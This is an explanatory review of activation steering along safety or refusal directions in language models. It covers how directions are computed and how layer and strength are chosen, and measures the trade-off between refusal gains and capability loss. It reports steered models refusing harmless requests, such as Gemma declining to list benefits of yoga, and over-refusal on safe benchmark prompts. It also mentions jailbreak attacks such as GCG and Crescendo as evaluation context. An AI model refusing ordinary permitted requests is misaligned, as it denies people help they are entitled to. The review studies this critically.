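# Steering language models along a safety direction: how much safety it adds and what it costs in capability

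## What does it mean to steer a model along a safety direction, and how are gains and losses counted?

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior while the model runs. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, and a developer adds another list chosen in advance to these numbers. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. Steering along a safety direction means adding a list that makes safer behavior more likely, such as refusing dangerous requests or answering honestly.

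Steering takes little compute compared with retraining. But in its simplest form, it adds the direction to every computation the model performs, including those for harmless requests. A model steered toward refusal may therefore also refuse a cooking question, and strong enough steering can damage its arithmetic or grammar. Judging whether steering is worthwhile requires measuring both the safety it adds and the ability it takes away, which are harder to measure than they seem.

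### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. A program called a tokenizer first splits the input into tokens and gives each its number in a fixed list. For example, "cat" might become token 1777 (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). The model looks that number up in a table it learned during training and finds a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the token.

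The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a layer in a transformer does not throw away the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write this as two additions per layer. With x for the vector of the current token, they are

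x̃ = x + Attn(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attn is the attention step, which brings in information from earlier in the text. MLP is a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. Each layer reads from and adds to a running total called the residual stream. An activation is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and activations of 1,600 numbers each, so a ten-token prompt produces 480 activations. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

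Each layer adds to the residual stream and later layers read the sum, so a vector that a developer adds at a middle layer affects every layer after it. The expectation that this will have an intelligible effect goes back to 2013 work on word vectors, which found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". Some properties, then, correspond to directions. Later work found approximate directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal in the activations of language models. Braun distinguishes the weak hypothesis that some features are roughly directions from the strong one that nearly all are, and considers the strong one almost certainly false. Steering needs only the weak hypothesis, provided it holds for the behavior being steered. When a single direction represents that behavior poorly, a vector that works on average can have no effect on a particular prompt, or have the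 opposite of the intended effect.

### Adding a direction

Write h for an activation, r for the safety direction and λ for the steering strength. In the notation of Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, steering replaces h with

h′ = h + λr

and the remaining layers process h′ in place of h. The direction r usually comes from a difference in means, for instance the average activation on prompts that the model refuses minus the average on prompts that it answers.

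Three coordinates are enough to follow the arithmetic. Take h = (2, 1, 2), r = (3, 0, −4) and λ = 0.5. Then λr = (1.5, 0, −2), and h′ = (3.5, 1, 0). To find how far an activation lies along r, first divide r by its length, which is √(9 + 16) = 5. This gives (0.6, 0, −0.8). Then multiply coordinate by coordinate and add up:

- before steering, 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4
- after steering, 0.6 × 3.5 + 0 × 1 − 0.8 × 0 = 2.1

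The component along r has risen by 2.5, which is λ times the length of r. If r were a refusal direction, the model would now be more likely to refuse. A negative λ makes the behavior less likely.

Steering moved the first coordinate of h from 2 to 3.5, which changes any feature the model encodes along it. The second coordinate, at right angles to r, is still 1, so features along it are unchanged. Features in real models are rarely at exact right angles to one another, which is one source of entanglement, meaning changes in behaviors other than the one being steered. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) calls these changes side effects.

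λ by itself is a poor guide to how hard the push is, because r has a length of its own. Arditi and colleagues add their vector once, which amounts to λ = 1. Sheng and colleagues trace the effects of strengths from 0 to 0.4. Nothing follows about which group pushed harder. A better quantity for comparison is the relative dose, the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activations it joins. In the example h has length 3, so if that is typical the relative dose is 2.5 / 3, or about 0.83. Activation lengths also differ from layer to layer, and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* builds the correction into the formula: it shrinks r to length 1 and scales the addition to the layer.

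Another weakness of plain addition is that it doesn't adjust for the activation's starting point. An activation that already lies 2.1 along r ends up at 4.6 after the same push. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) counts this among the technique's major limitations, since λ then no longer determines how strongly the steered model shows the behavior. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that one fixed vector can also shift the next-token probabilities differently in different contexts, because the layers after the steered one process it differently.

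### From "Love" minus "Hate" to a refusal direction

Researchers were altering activations to control text before this was called steering. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier to shift a model's activations during generation. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent to find steering vectors, which required a new search for each vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) avoided this search in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the difference to the model's activations as it processes a third prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A vector for weddings raised the share of completions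 that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

That paper already reported a loss of fluency. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, activation addition lowered the average toxicity score of OPT, an open model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112, but raised its disfluency score from 8.9 to 13.8 (lower is better).

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, gave the wider field one of its names. They proposed studying and controlling models through whole activation patterns, whereas other interpretability research starts from single neurons and circuits. They found directions for honesty, power-seeking, emotion and harmfulness, among others. One of their experiments is an early example of the trade-off that the field has studied since. They gave Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, 500 new instructions, half of them harmful. When the instructions came with an automated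 attack called GCG, adding a harmfulness direction to every prompt raised refusals of harmful instructions from 16% to 81%, but lowered the share of harmless instructions that the model followed from 98% to 92%. Without the attack, the model already refused 99% of the harmful instructions, which left little room for improvement, and adding the direction still lowered the share of harmless instructions it followed from 94% to 86%.

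Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair of prompts with an average over many pairs, to cancel out anything peculiar to one pair. They add the vector only at tokens after the user's prompt. On multiple-choice questions, steering toward refusal raised the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave to the refusing option from 0.78 to 0.86. But in free text from the 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 rated the amount of refusal at 4.62 on a ten-point scale both with and without the vector. A direction could thus shift a model's choice between two options without changing how much it refuses in its written answers.

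Arditi and colleagues showed the effect in written answers. They computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions and added it at one layer, at every token, in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. With this vector added, the models refused a test set of 100 harmless instructions that they normally answer. Google's Gemma 7B, asked to list three benefits of yoga for physical health, replied that it could not, because yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

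So a single direction is enough to cause refusal. It is less certain what the direction represents, and Arditi and colleagues leave open the possibility that it encodes something like harm or danger. The yoga answer fits that reading fairly well, since the model supplied a hazard when it declined. The refusals in this demonstration are all ones that nobody would want.

### Counting safety

The simplest safety measure is the refusal rate on unsafe prompts, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Most chat models already decline nearly all harmful requests that are stated plainly, so steering can raise this rate only slightly. Studies of steering therefore use jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak prompts that obtain a harmful answer, and the defense success rate is the share that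 do not.

All of these depend on a person, or more often a program, judging what the model did. A common shortcut is to search the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Under this rule, an answer that apologizes and then complies counts as a refusal, and nonsense without an apology counts as compliance. Arditi and colleagues therefore report a refusal score, which comes from phrase matching, separately from a safety score, for which a second model classifies the answer as safe or unsafe. But nonsense contains nothing harmful, so a model that steering has broken can get a high safety score. This matters more for steering than for most safety methods because large steering strengths are known to degrade the text, which is why Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers.

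The choice of judge can change the measured attack success rate by more than steering does. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks against three open models. The average attack success rate was 68.3% when the results were scored by keyword matching, 20.0% by a trained classifier, and 26.8% by a model that followed a written scoring guide. They add that disagreement between judges does not by itself show which one is wrong. If one paper reports a thirty-point gain from steering and another reports ten, the difference may come entirely from the choice of judge.

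Using one judge throughout helps, though less than one might hope. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out why. Let a be the true attack success rate, t the share of harmful answers that the judge recognizes, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. On average the measured rate is

t × a + f × (1 − a)

In their example, two models have the same true rate, 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are still 0.60 (t = 0.90, f = 0.30) and 0.46 (t = 0.76, f = 0.16), because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. Steering changes the style of a model's answers, sometimes drastically, so the judge could easily make different kinds of mistakes on the steered and unsteered versions of one model.

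Chouldechova and colleagues raise two further problems. The first is that success rates from one try and from many tries measure different things. If a prompt has a 1% chance of drawing out a harmful answer, and the tester counts it as a success when any of 392 tries works, it will succeed about 98% of the time. The second is that some test prompts labeled harmful are harmless, so a steered model that refuses them scores as safer without being safer. One published set of 160 prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one of its ten prompts on political activities a clear violation of the policy they were meant to test.

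A cruder way to get a perfect safety result is to refuse everything. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) calls such a model "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". Steering can come close to producing one. When Sheng and colleagues added a plain refusal direction to Llama-3.1-8B on every prompt, the defense success rate against seven attacks rose from 48% to 100%, but the share of safe questions the model answered fell from 92.4% to 4%.

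Those questions came from XSTest, the standard test for over-refusal, which is the refusal of a harmless prompt. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. They separate full refusals from partial ones, in which the model declines and then helps anyway, or helps with only some of the request. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate is 38% if only full refusals count and nearly 60% if partial ones count too.

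XSTest's safe prompts all sound a little dangerous, so a good score on them is weak evidence about how a steered model handles essays, spreadsheets or code. Röttger and colleagues also count any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, however inaccurate, so a steered model could answer every safe prompt wrongly and still show no over-refusal.

### Counting capability

To learn whether a steered model still performs well, researchers compare its scores on ordinary benchmarks with those of the unsteered model. The benchmarks below are the most common in work on steering.

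| Benchmark | What it tests | What the score usually reports |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge and problem-solving in 57 subjects, by multiple choice | Share of correct choices |
| GSM8K | Grade-school math word problems with several steps | Share of correct final answers |
| MATH | Harder problems from mathematics competitions | Share of correct final answers |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | Share of true answers, often by multiple choice |
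| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check, such as a length or a format | Share of instructions followed |
| AlpacaEval | Open-ended requests of the kind users make | How often a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer |
| XSTest | Safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones | Share of safe prompts answered |

TruthfulQA scores are hard to interpret because a change can reflect a difference in knowledge, in honesty or only in willingness to discuss the subject. The benchmark's categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which Arditi and colleagues observe are close to the topics models refuse. AlpacaEval scores depend on which answers are used as the reference. Sheng and colleagues set the unsteered model's score at 50%, so a lower score means that the judge tended to prefer the unsteered model's answers.

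A steered model's score can fall because the model refuses questions or because it answers them incorrectly. Neither earns credit on GSM8K, but a user can see a refusal and may not notice a wrong answer. The two problems also need different fixes. A model that refuses still has the ability to answer, so a rule that withholds steering from harmless prompts could recover the lost score. An increase in wrong answers suggests that the added vector has disturbed the computation that produces the answer.

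The two are easy to separate if someone counts the refusals. Let q be the share of questions that the model refuses and c its accuracy on those it attempts. Overall accuracy is (1 − q) × c. Suppose steering lowers a score from 80% to 60%. If the model now refuses a quarter of the questions, its accuracy on the rest is 60 / 75, still 80%, and the whole loss is loss by refusal. If it refuses none, the whole loss is loss by error. (The split is only approximate when a model refuses mostly hard questions or mostly easy ones, since c then describes a different mix.)

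Published results include examples of both, as well as some that are hard to classify. Sheng and colleagues evaluated CAST, a conditional steering method that adds the refusal direction only when a test on the activations marks a prompt as harmful. With CAST, all three models they tried scored 0% on both GSM8K and MATH. They attribute this to the test, which misclassified math problems as malicious prompts and so triggered refusals. If they are right, the models had not lost any mathematical ability.

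The small MMLU loss that Panickssery and colleagues measured looks more like error than refusal. They reduced each question to two options and recorded the average probability of the correct letter, so the model could not write out a refusal. Adding the refusal vector lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.59. Adding any of their six other vectors changed it by at most 0.02, though subtracting them lowered it by 0.02 to 0.06. Guessing between two options would score 0.5, so the unsteered model was only 0.13 above chance, and adding the refusal vector removed nearly a third of that margin. Panickssery and colleagues nonetheless regard the effect of steering on MMLU as insignificant.

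The results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B are harder to interpret. When Sheng and colleagues steered it with a plain refusal direction on every prompt, it still answered 71.6% of the safe XSTest prompts, but its GSM8K score fell from 96% to 1%. If refusals alone explained the drop, the model would have to refuse math problems far more often than safe questions chosen to sound dangerous. CAST shows that this is possible, but it seems at least as likely that the model attempted the problems and failed. The XSTest figure does not rule out failed attempts, because a garbled attempt counts as an answer on that test.

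Gains and losses also depend on the steering strength and the layer, so a single pair of numbers describes only one setting of a method. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) proposes reporting a behavior–capability frontier instead, which gives, for each direction, the largest gain in the intended behavior that keeps losses on a set of protected benchmarks within a stated limit. Without a measure like this, one method may look safer than another only because it was tested at a higher strength.

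## How is a safety direction found, and how are the layer and strength chosen?

To find a safety direction, a developer runs the model on two sets of text, one that shows the safer behavior and one that shows its opposite, and records the activations. An estimator then turns the activations into a single vector. Different estimators can give quite different vectors from the same activations. The developer also has to choose the layer at which to add the vector and how strongly to add it, usually by trying many combinations.

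### Five ways to compute a direction

The most common way to find a safety direction is to take the difference in means, r = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the average activation on refused prompts and μ₋ is the average on answered prompts.

Suppose the activations average (4, 1, 0) for refused prompts and (1, 1, 4) for answered ones. The difference between these averages is r = (3, 0, −4). The second coordinate is zero because its average is the same in both sets. With this estimator, adding r at strength λ = 1 moves an activation from the answered average exactly to the refused average.

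The two sets need not consist of matched pairs, as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) points out. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Braun computed directions for 36 behaviors in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and found that about 150 examples of each kind were enough for most of them. The result then had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the direction from 500 examples. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

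When there is no obvious opposite set, a common workaround is to subtract the average over the whole dataset instead, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. If a share p of the dataset shows the behavior, the resulting vector is (1 − p) times the ordinary difference in means, so it is shorter but points in the same direction.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. To use it for steering, the developer arranges the examples in pairs, subtracts one activation from the other within each pair, and takes

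v = first principal component of d₁, d₂, …, where dᵢ is the difference within pair i

Unlike difference in means, this method requires matched pairs. It can also miss the safety direction, because ordinary PCA subtracts the average of the differences before measuring how they vary, and that average is what the developer wants. For example, suppose two pairs have differences (3, 2, −4) and (3, −2, −4). Their average is (3, 0, −4). Subtracting it leaves (0, 2, 0) and (0, −2, 0), so PCA returns the second coordinate axis, which is perpendicular to the average.

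Two methods avoid this problem. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* flips the sign of each difference at random. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers a version that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its members. The part that the pairs share then counts as variation. In the example, the midpoint version gives (0.6, 0, −0.8), which is r scaled to length 1. PCA can't distinguish v from −v, so *EasySteer* also checks which set lies further along v, and reverses v if the wrong set does.

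A linear probe is a simple classifier. Here it predicts from an activation h whether the model will refuse:

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the number b until the predictions fit the labels, and w then serves as the direction. This requires labeled examples, but they don't have to be paired. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) shows that if w starts at zero, the first training step moves it roughly along the difference in means. Later steps can turn w away from that difference, because training favors any direction that separates the two sets well. A direction can do this even when the gap between the sets is tiny, if both sets vary little along it.

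Im and Li compared these three estimators on multiple-choice questions, again with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They steered at the same layer each time and used the best of six strengths for each estimator. On questions about refusal, accuracy was 90% with difference in means, 80% with a probe and 64% with PCA. Difference in means also came first on the other six behaviors. They also prove that, among all fixed vectors, adding the difference in means minimizes the average squared distance between the activations of the unwanted answers and those of their wanted partners. This is a standard property of averages, and distances between activations may not match differences in the model's behavior.

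PCA's low score may depend on the version used. Im and Li use the direction of highest variance among the differences, the version that fails in the example above. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, found PCA promising against hallucination in some models. But the five methods they tested also differ in how they apply the direction, so their results do not isolate the effect of how it is found.

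A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a different starting point. It is a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features out of many thousands:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed vector that the SAE learns in training, and each f is the activity of one feature, which is zero for most features on any given token. A developer who finds a feature that is active during refusals can use its d as the safety direction, or clamp its f at a fixed value. However, the feature may not cause the refusals. Training the SAE requires no labels, but it requires a very large number of activations, and someone then has to work out what the features represent. Steering with one feature's d may also activate other features. Braun describes a method by Chalnev and colleagues that learns which features a steering vector activates, then designs a vector that activates the wanted feature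 and as few others as possible.

Finally, a developer can train the vector itself. The model's weights stay frozen, r starts as random numbers, and gradient descent adjusts it so as to minimize

− sum of log P(y given x, with r added)

over a set of prompts x with wanted answers y. Subramani and colleagues found their vectors this way in 2022, and according to Braun these could make GPT-2 reproduce chosen sentences almost perfectly. Of the five estimators, only this one directly optimizes what the model writes. The price is that it takes written target answers and much more computation than an average does. With few examples, the vector may also fit those particular answers and carry over poorly to new prompts.

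### Which token and which layer

A prompt has one activation per token at every layer, so the developer must choose which token to read. Because attention uses only earlier text, the activation at a token in the middle of a request can't reflect how the request ends. Arditi and colleagues read the tokens that the chat format inserts between the user's instruction and the model's answer. The last of these tokens gave the best direction in nine of their 13 models. Panickssery and colleagues use multiple-choice questions as examples and read the token of the answer letter. Each question appears in two otherwise identical texts, one with the refusing letter filled in and one with the other letter.

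Most developers steer at middle layers. In the earliest layers, the model has probably not yet combined the words of a request into a representation of the request as harmful. In the last layers, a direction may do little more than make particular words more likely, such as the "I" that begins many refusals ("I cannot"). Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers for this reason, and Siu and colleagues searched between 25% and 80% of the model's depth.

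The layers that Arditi and colleagues chose still range from 26% of the way through the model, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, to 78%, in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen. There is more agreement within one model. For the smallest Llama 2, they chose the activation that enters layer 14. *How Far Can You Steer?*, which uses multiple-choice examples and a different search, chose the activation that leaves layer 13, which is the same point in the network. For refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, *How Far Can You Steer?* used the same search and chose layer 18 of 28, well past the middle.

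Arditi and colleagues tested the direction from every combination of token and layer on 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They measured refusal by the probability that the answer would open with a typical refusal token, because generating full answers would have been slow. A direction qualified if adding it made refusal of harmless instructions more likely than not, on average, and if removing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless instructions. Of these, they chose the direction whose removal made refusal of harmful instructions least likely.

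These rules are better suited to studying what causes refusal than to finding a safeguard. Both the ranking and the check for side effects concern removing the direction, and no rule limits the damage from adding it. The selected direction may not be good at producing refusals either. When it is added to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the average score on harmless instructions corresponds to a refusal probability of about 53%, which barely passes. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the score corresponds to more than 99.9%.

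The sweep in *How Far Can You Steer?* covers layers and strengths together. For refusal, 275 pairs of examples go into computing the directions, 92 into choosing the layer, and 91 into a final test. The score is the probability that the model gives to the refusing option out of two. The steps are:

1. Compute a direction at every layer.
2. Add each direction at its own layer, once with strength 1 and once with strength −1, and find the layer where the two scores differ most.
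3. Take the nine layers centered on that one, and try nine strengths at each, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5.
4. At each of the nine layers, add the largest increase in the score to the largest decrease, and keep the layer with the highest total.
5. Measure capability at that layer only, and use the result to choose the strength.

For a model with 32 layers, steps 2 and 3 involve about 120 settings per behavior. Capability doesn't affect the choice until the last step, so step 4 would eliminate a neighboring layer that has a slightly smaller effect but does much less damage to capability. Because step 4 rewards movement in both directions, it can also favor a layer where steering reduces refusal well but increases it only fairly well.

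### Strength and relative dose

The same strength λ can have very different effects at different layers, so the relative dose is the quantity to compare. In the earlier example, λ was 0.5, r had length 5 and activations had length 3, which gave a relative dose of 0.83. Activations often grow longer with depth because each layer adds to the residual stream. If they typically have length 12 at a later layer and r still has length 5, the same λ gives a relative dose of only 0.21, and matching the earlier dose would take λ = 2. Activation lengths also differ between models, so a strength that is moderate in one model can be negligible or destructive in another.

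A strength of 1 also changes the activations by a different amount depending on how the direction was estimated. A principal component has length 1, while the length of a difference in means is the distance between the two averages. Im and Li scale their probe weights to the standard deviation of the activations along that direction.

Past a certain point, increasing the steering strength can weaken the intended behavior. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 toward 50 behaviors, ranging from double spacing and extraversion to deception and impersonating Marie Curie. They tried strengths from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers. The behavior typically became more pronounced at low strengths, peaked, and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell as strength increased. The text has already lost some quality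 by the time the behavior peaks, so the strength that maximizes a safety score is unlikely to be the best one to use.

Bas and Novak also found that directions computed from more examples still work at higher strengths, which they attribute to the direction being more stable. Another possible reason is that their vectors became shorter as they added examples, so the same strength produced a smaller push.

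### Predicting whether a direction will work

A sweep takes time, so it would help to know in advance which directions are likely to steer well. Bas and Novak tested whether steering works better when the two sets of activations lie farther apart. Across their 50 behaviors, this separation explained almost none of the variation in success (R² = 0.002). However, it is not entirely clear how they measured separation, because they describe it in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between the behavior scores of the examples. They also measure success by the steered model's final score, so a model that shows a behavior strongly without steering would score well.

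Braun reached a different result by dividing the gap between the two sets by their spread. After projecting all activations onto the direction, the measure is

d′ = gap between the two averages / √(average of the two variances)

A gap of 5 gives a d′ of 5 if each set has a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is 10, the same gap gives a d′ of 0.5, and the sets mostly overlap. Among the 36 behaviors, those with a higher d′ tended to have larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

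Agreement among the pairs also predicted how easily a behavior could be steered. Braun measured this agreement as the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final direction. When the pairs disagree, their differences partly cancel, which makes the average vector shorter. A typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector for the behaviors that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest.

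Across all 36 behaviors, steering made the wanted answer less likely on about a third of the test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% for individual behaviors. Braun attributes this to behaviors that no single direction represents well, because the change needed varies by prompt. If that is right, better examples will not fix the problem. Consistent with this, Braun tested seven ways of writing the examples, some with explicit instructions or five worked demonstrations, and all gave similarly unreliable vectors. This is more troubling for a safeguard than a weak average effect, because steering would make the model less safe on some prompts.

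In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied the model's last step, which produces the next-token probabilities, to activations from earlier layers and measured how often the correct next word ranked first. This share is the concept's linear accessibility at that layer. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, the higher a concept's peak accessibility, the more steering could raise the probability of the chosen answer, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, Europe or Asia reached an accessibility of 41%, and steering raised the probability by 0.20. For the choice between "dangerous" and "safe", both figures were practically zero.

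The accuracy of a linear probe did not predict where steering would work. On a separate group of concepts, such as arithmetic and the order of weekdays, probes classified more than 93% of examples correctly at every layer of the same model, including early layers where steering had no effect. Each activation has 2,304 numbers, so a classifier can nearly always find some way to tell two groups apart. Steering also requires the direction to point toward the right words once it reaches the output. For the same reason, the rule about middle layers failed for these concepts. Their accessibility was zero in the first 16 of the model's 26 layers, and adding the vector at the middle layer had almost no effect.

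The correlations somewhat overstate how well accessibility predicts steering effect, because many of the 24 concepts score near zero on both. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in two of the models but stays at 0.84 or higher in the other three.

It is also unclear how far the finding extends to safety, because all the answers were single words, whereas a refusal can take many forms. Billa ran a small test on refusal, using 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts and a Llama model with one billion parameters. The effect of steering at each layer correlated at 0.945 with separability, meaning how well the refusal direction separated the two sets of prompts. But that comparison covers only eight layers and uses separability in place of accessibility, so whether accessibility predicts success in steering toward refusal remains untested.

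### What a direction picks up by accident

An estimator captures any consistent difference between the two sets, including ones the developer didn't intend. If the refusing option were always labeled A, the direction would partly steer the model toward writing "A". Developers can balance the letters, but Braun cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which a model's preference for certain answer tokens still distorted the results.

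Harmful and harmless instructions are harder to match by topic. The harmful instructions that Arditi and colleagues used include requests about trespassing and phishing, while the harmless ones include a request for two benefits of going to college. The two sets differ in topic as well as in whether the model refuses, so the direction may reflect both differences. Using harmless questions about crime would reduce the difference in topic.

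The format of the examples also strongly affects the direction. Braun computed directions for the same behavior from differently written examples and found cosine similarities as low as 0.07, which is close to a right angle, although the directions steered about equally well. When the examples contained an explicit instruction and no filled-in answer, the differences within each pair pointed in almost the same direction, and ten pairs were enough for a stable result. That direction steered no better, probably because every pair contained the same instruction and the similarity largely reflected it. High agreement between pairs is therefore an encouraging sign only when comparing behaviors in a single format.

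In *How Far Can You Steer?*, random directions and directions computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect, so the labels matter. But a direction that reflects a quirk of format would pass both checks if that quirk always accompanied the label. A better test is to change the format and see whether the effect remains. The paper's refusal directions come from answer letters, and the sweep also used answer letters to choose their layers and strengths. When the steered models wrote free answers, a judge model rated their refusal at 2.51 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.62 without steering.

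## What happens when a refusal direction is amplified on every prompt?

The model refuses more harmful requests, but it refuses many more harmless ones too and gets more ordinary questions wrong. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues studied all three effects systematically in an early paper, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They steered Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft that already had extensive safety training, and used a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature as the refusal direction.

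### Choosing and clamping one feature

O'Brien and colleagues trained SAEs at every sixth layer of the 32-layer Phi-3 Mini and kept the one for layer 6, which had by far the lowest training loss. Most developers steer at later layers. The SAE has 24,576 features, and 32 are active on any one token.

To find features to amplify, the researchers asked the model for a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. The model refused, and 52 features were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each feature to 12 in turn and counted refusals on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, many of them phrased as role play or hypothetical scenarios. Feature 22373 raised refusals of unsafe prompts the most, from 58% to 97%, so they used it in their main experiments. It also raised refusals of safe prompts from 6% to 65%. The runner-up, feature 20528, raised refusals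 to 84% on unsafe prompts and only 18% on safe ones. It would have ranked first if they had compared features by the gap between the two rates, so some of the over-refusal in their main results comes from their choice of feature.

Clamping is closely related to adding a vector. An SAE reproduces an activation imperfectly, and O'Brien and colleagues add the missing part back after changing the feature. If f is the feature's current activity, c the clamp value and d the feature's fixed vector, the result is

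h′ = h + (c − f)d

With c = 10, an activation receives 10d if the feature is inactive and 6d if the feature's activity is already 4. A refusal feature should be inactive on harmless prompts, so these receive the largest addition, while prompts the model would have refused anyway receive a smaller one.

### What Phi-3 Mini gained and lost

O'Brien and colleagues ran their main tests with the feature clamped at 10, which they considered a balanced setting, and at 12, for uses where safety comes first. They also tested the unsteered model with a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) to be responsible, avoid harmful or misleading content, and refuse further interaction with users who kept pressing. All figures are percentages.

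| Measure | Unsteered | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 | System prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Wild Guard prompts refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 69.5 |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | 90.5 | 92.0 | 94.0 | 96.5 |
| Attack success rate, Crescendo | 55.9 | 42.7 | 32.6 | 29.4 |
| Safe Wild Guard prompts refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 18.1 |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6 | 36.4 | 45.6 | 55.2 |
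| MMLU | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0 | 60.1 | 53.8 | 67.2 |
| GSM8K | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 | 83.5 |

Most of the safety gain came from the first ten units of clamping. Going from 10 to 12 increased refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts by about 5 points, but it also increased over-refusal on the same test by 28 points and lowered scores by 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K. Few developers would want the stronger setting given these results, even for a product where safety comes first.

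The system prompt was much less effective on Wild Guard but left the benchmark scores almost unchanged. With it, the model refused more than half of the safe XSTest prompts, a higher share than with either clamp, though O'Brien and colleagues count partial refusals as refusals on this test. They also tried attention steering, which makes chosen parts of the attention step give more weight to the system prompt. With 64 attention heads steered, the model refused 91.6% of unsafe Wild Guard prompts, about as many as with the clamp at 10. Its MMLU and GSM8K scores, 56.3% and 69.1%, were also close to those at that clamp, but it refused 56.4% of safe Wild Guard prompts.

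Crescendo is an attack that takes up to ten conversation turns. GPT-4o played the attacker in 90 to 110 conversations on each of five harmful topics. Steering lowered the average attack success rate, though unevenly. At a clamp of 12, the success rate fell from 88% to 45% for Molotov cocktails and from 80% to 40% for malware. At a clamp of 10, it rose from 24% to 28% for a false account of the gender pay gap.

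In the table, the system prompt does better against Crescendo than either clamp, but a second set of Crescendo results in the paper's appendix casts doubt on this. Those results are also for the unsteered model with a system prompt, and the single-turn refusal rates beside them are identical to those in the main results, so the setup appears to be the same. Yet the average attack success rate is 71.2% in the appendix and 29.4% in the main results. On malware alone, it is 100% in the appendix and 8% in the main results. O'Brien and colleagues cite the difficulty of using a language model as the judge. Whatever the cause, the discrepancy is larger than the difference between steering and prompting, so the experiment doesn't show which of them protects better over several turns.

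### Wrong answers to ordinary questions

O'Brien and colleagues checked the steered model's answers to MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K for refusals and found none. The scores dropped entirely because the model answered more questions incorrectly.

The drop on MMLU is worse than it looks, because guessing among four options already earns 25%. The unsteered model scored 43.8 points above that and the model steered at a clamp of 12 scored 11 points above it, so steering removed three-quarters of the margin. The steered model also chose option C far more often than any other, although the correct answers are spread fairly evenly over the four letters. On a GSM8K question about a building with 15 floors of 8 units each, three-quarters of them occupied, the steered model answered that 270 units were empty. The building has only 120 units, and the correct answer is 30.

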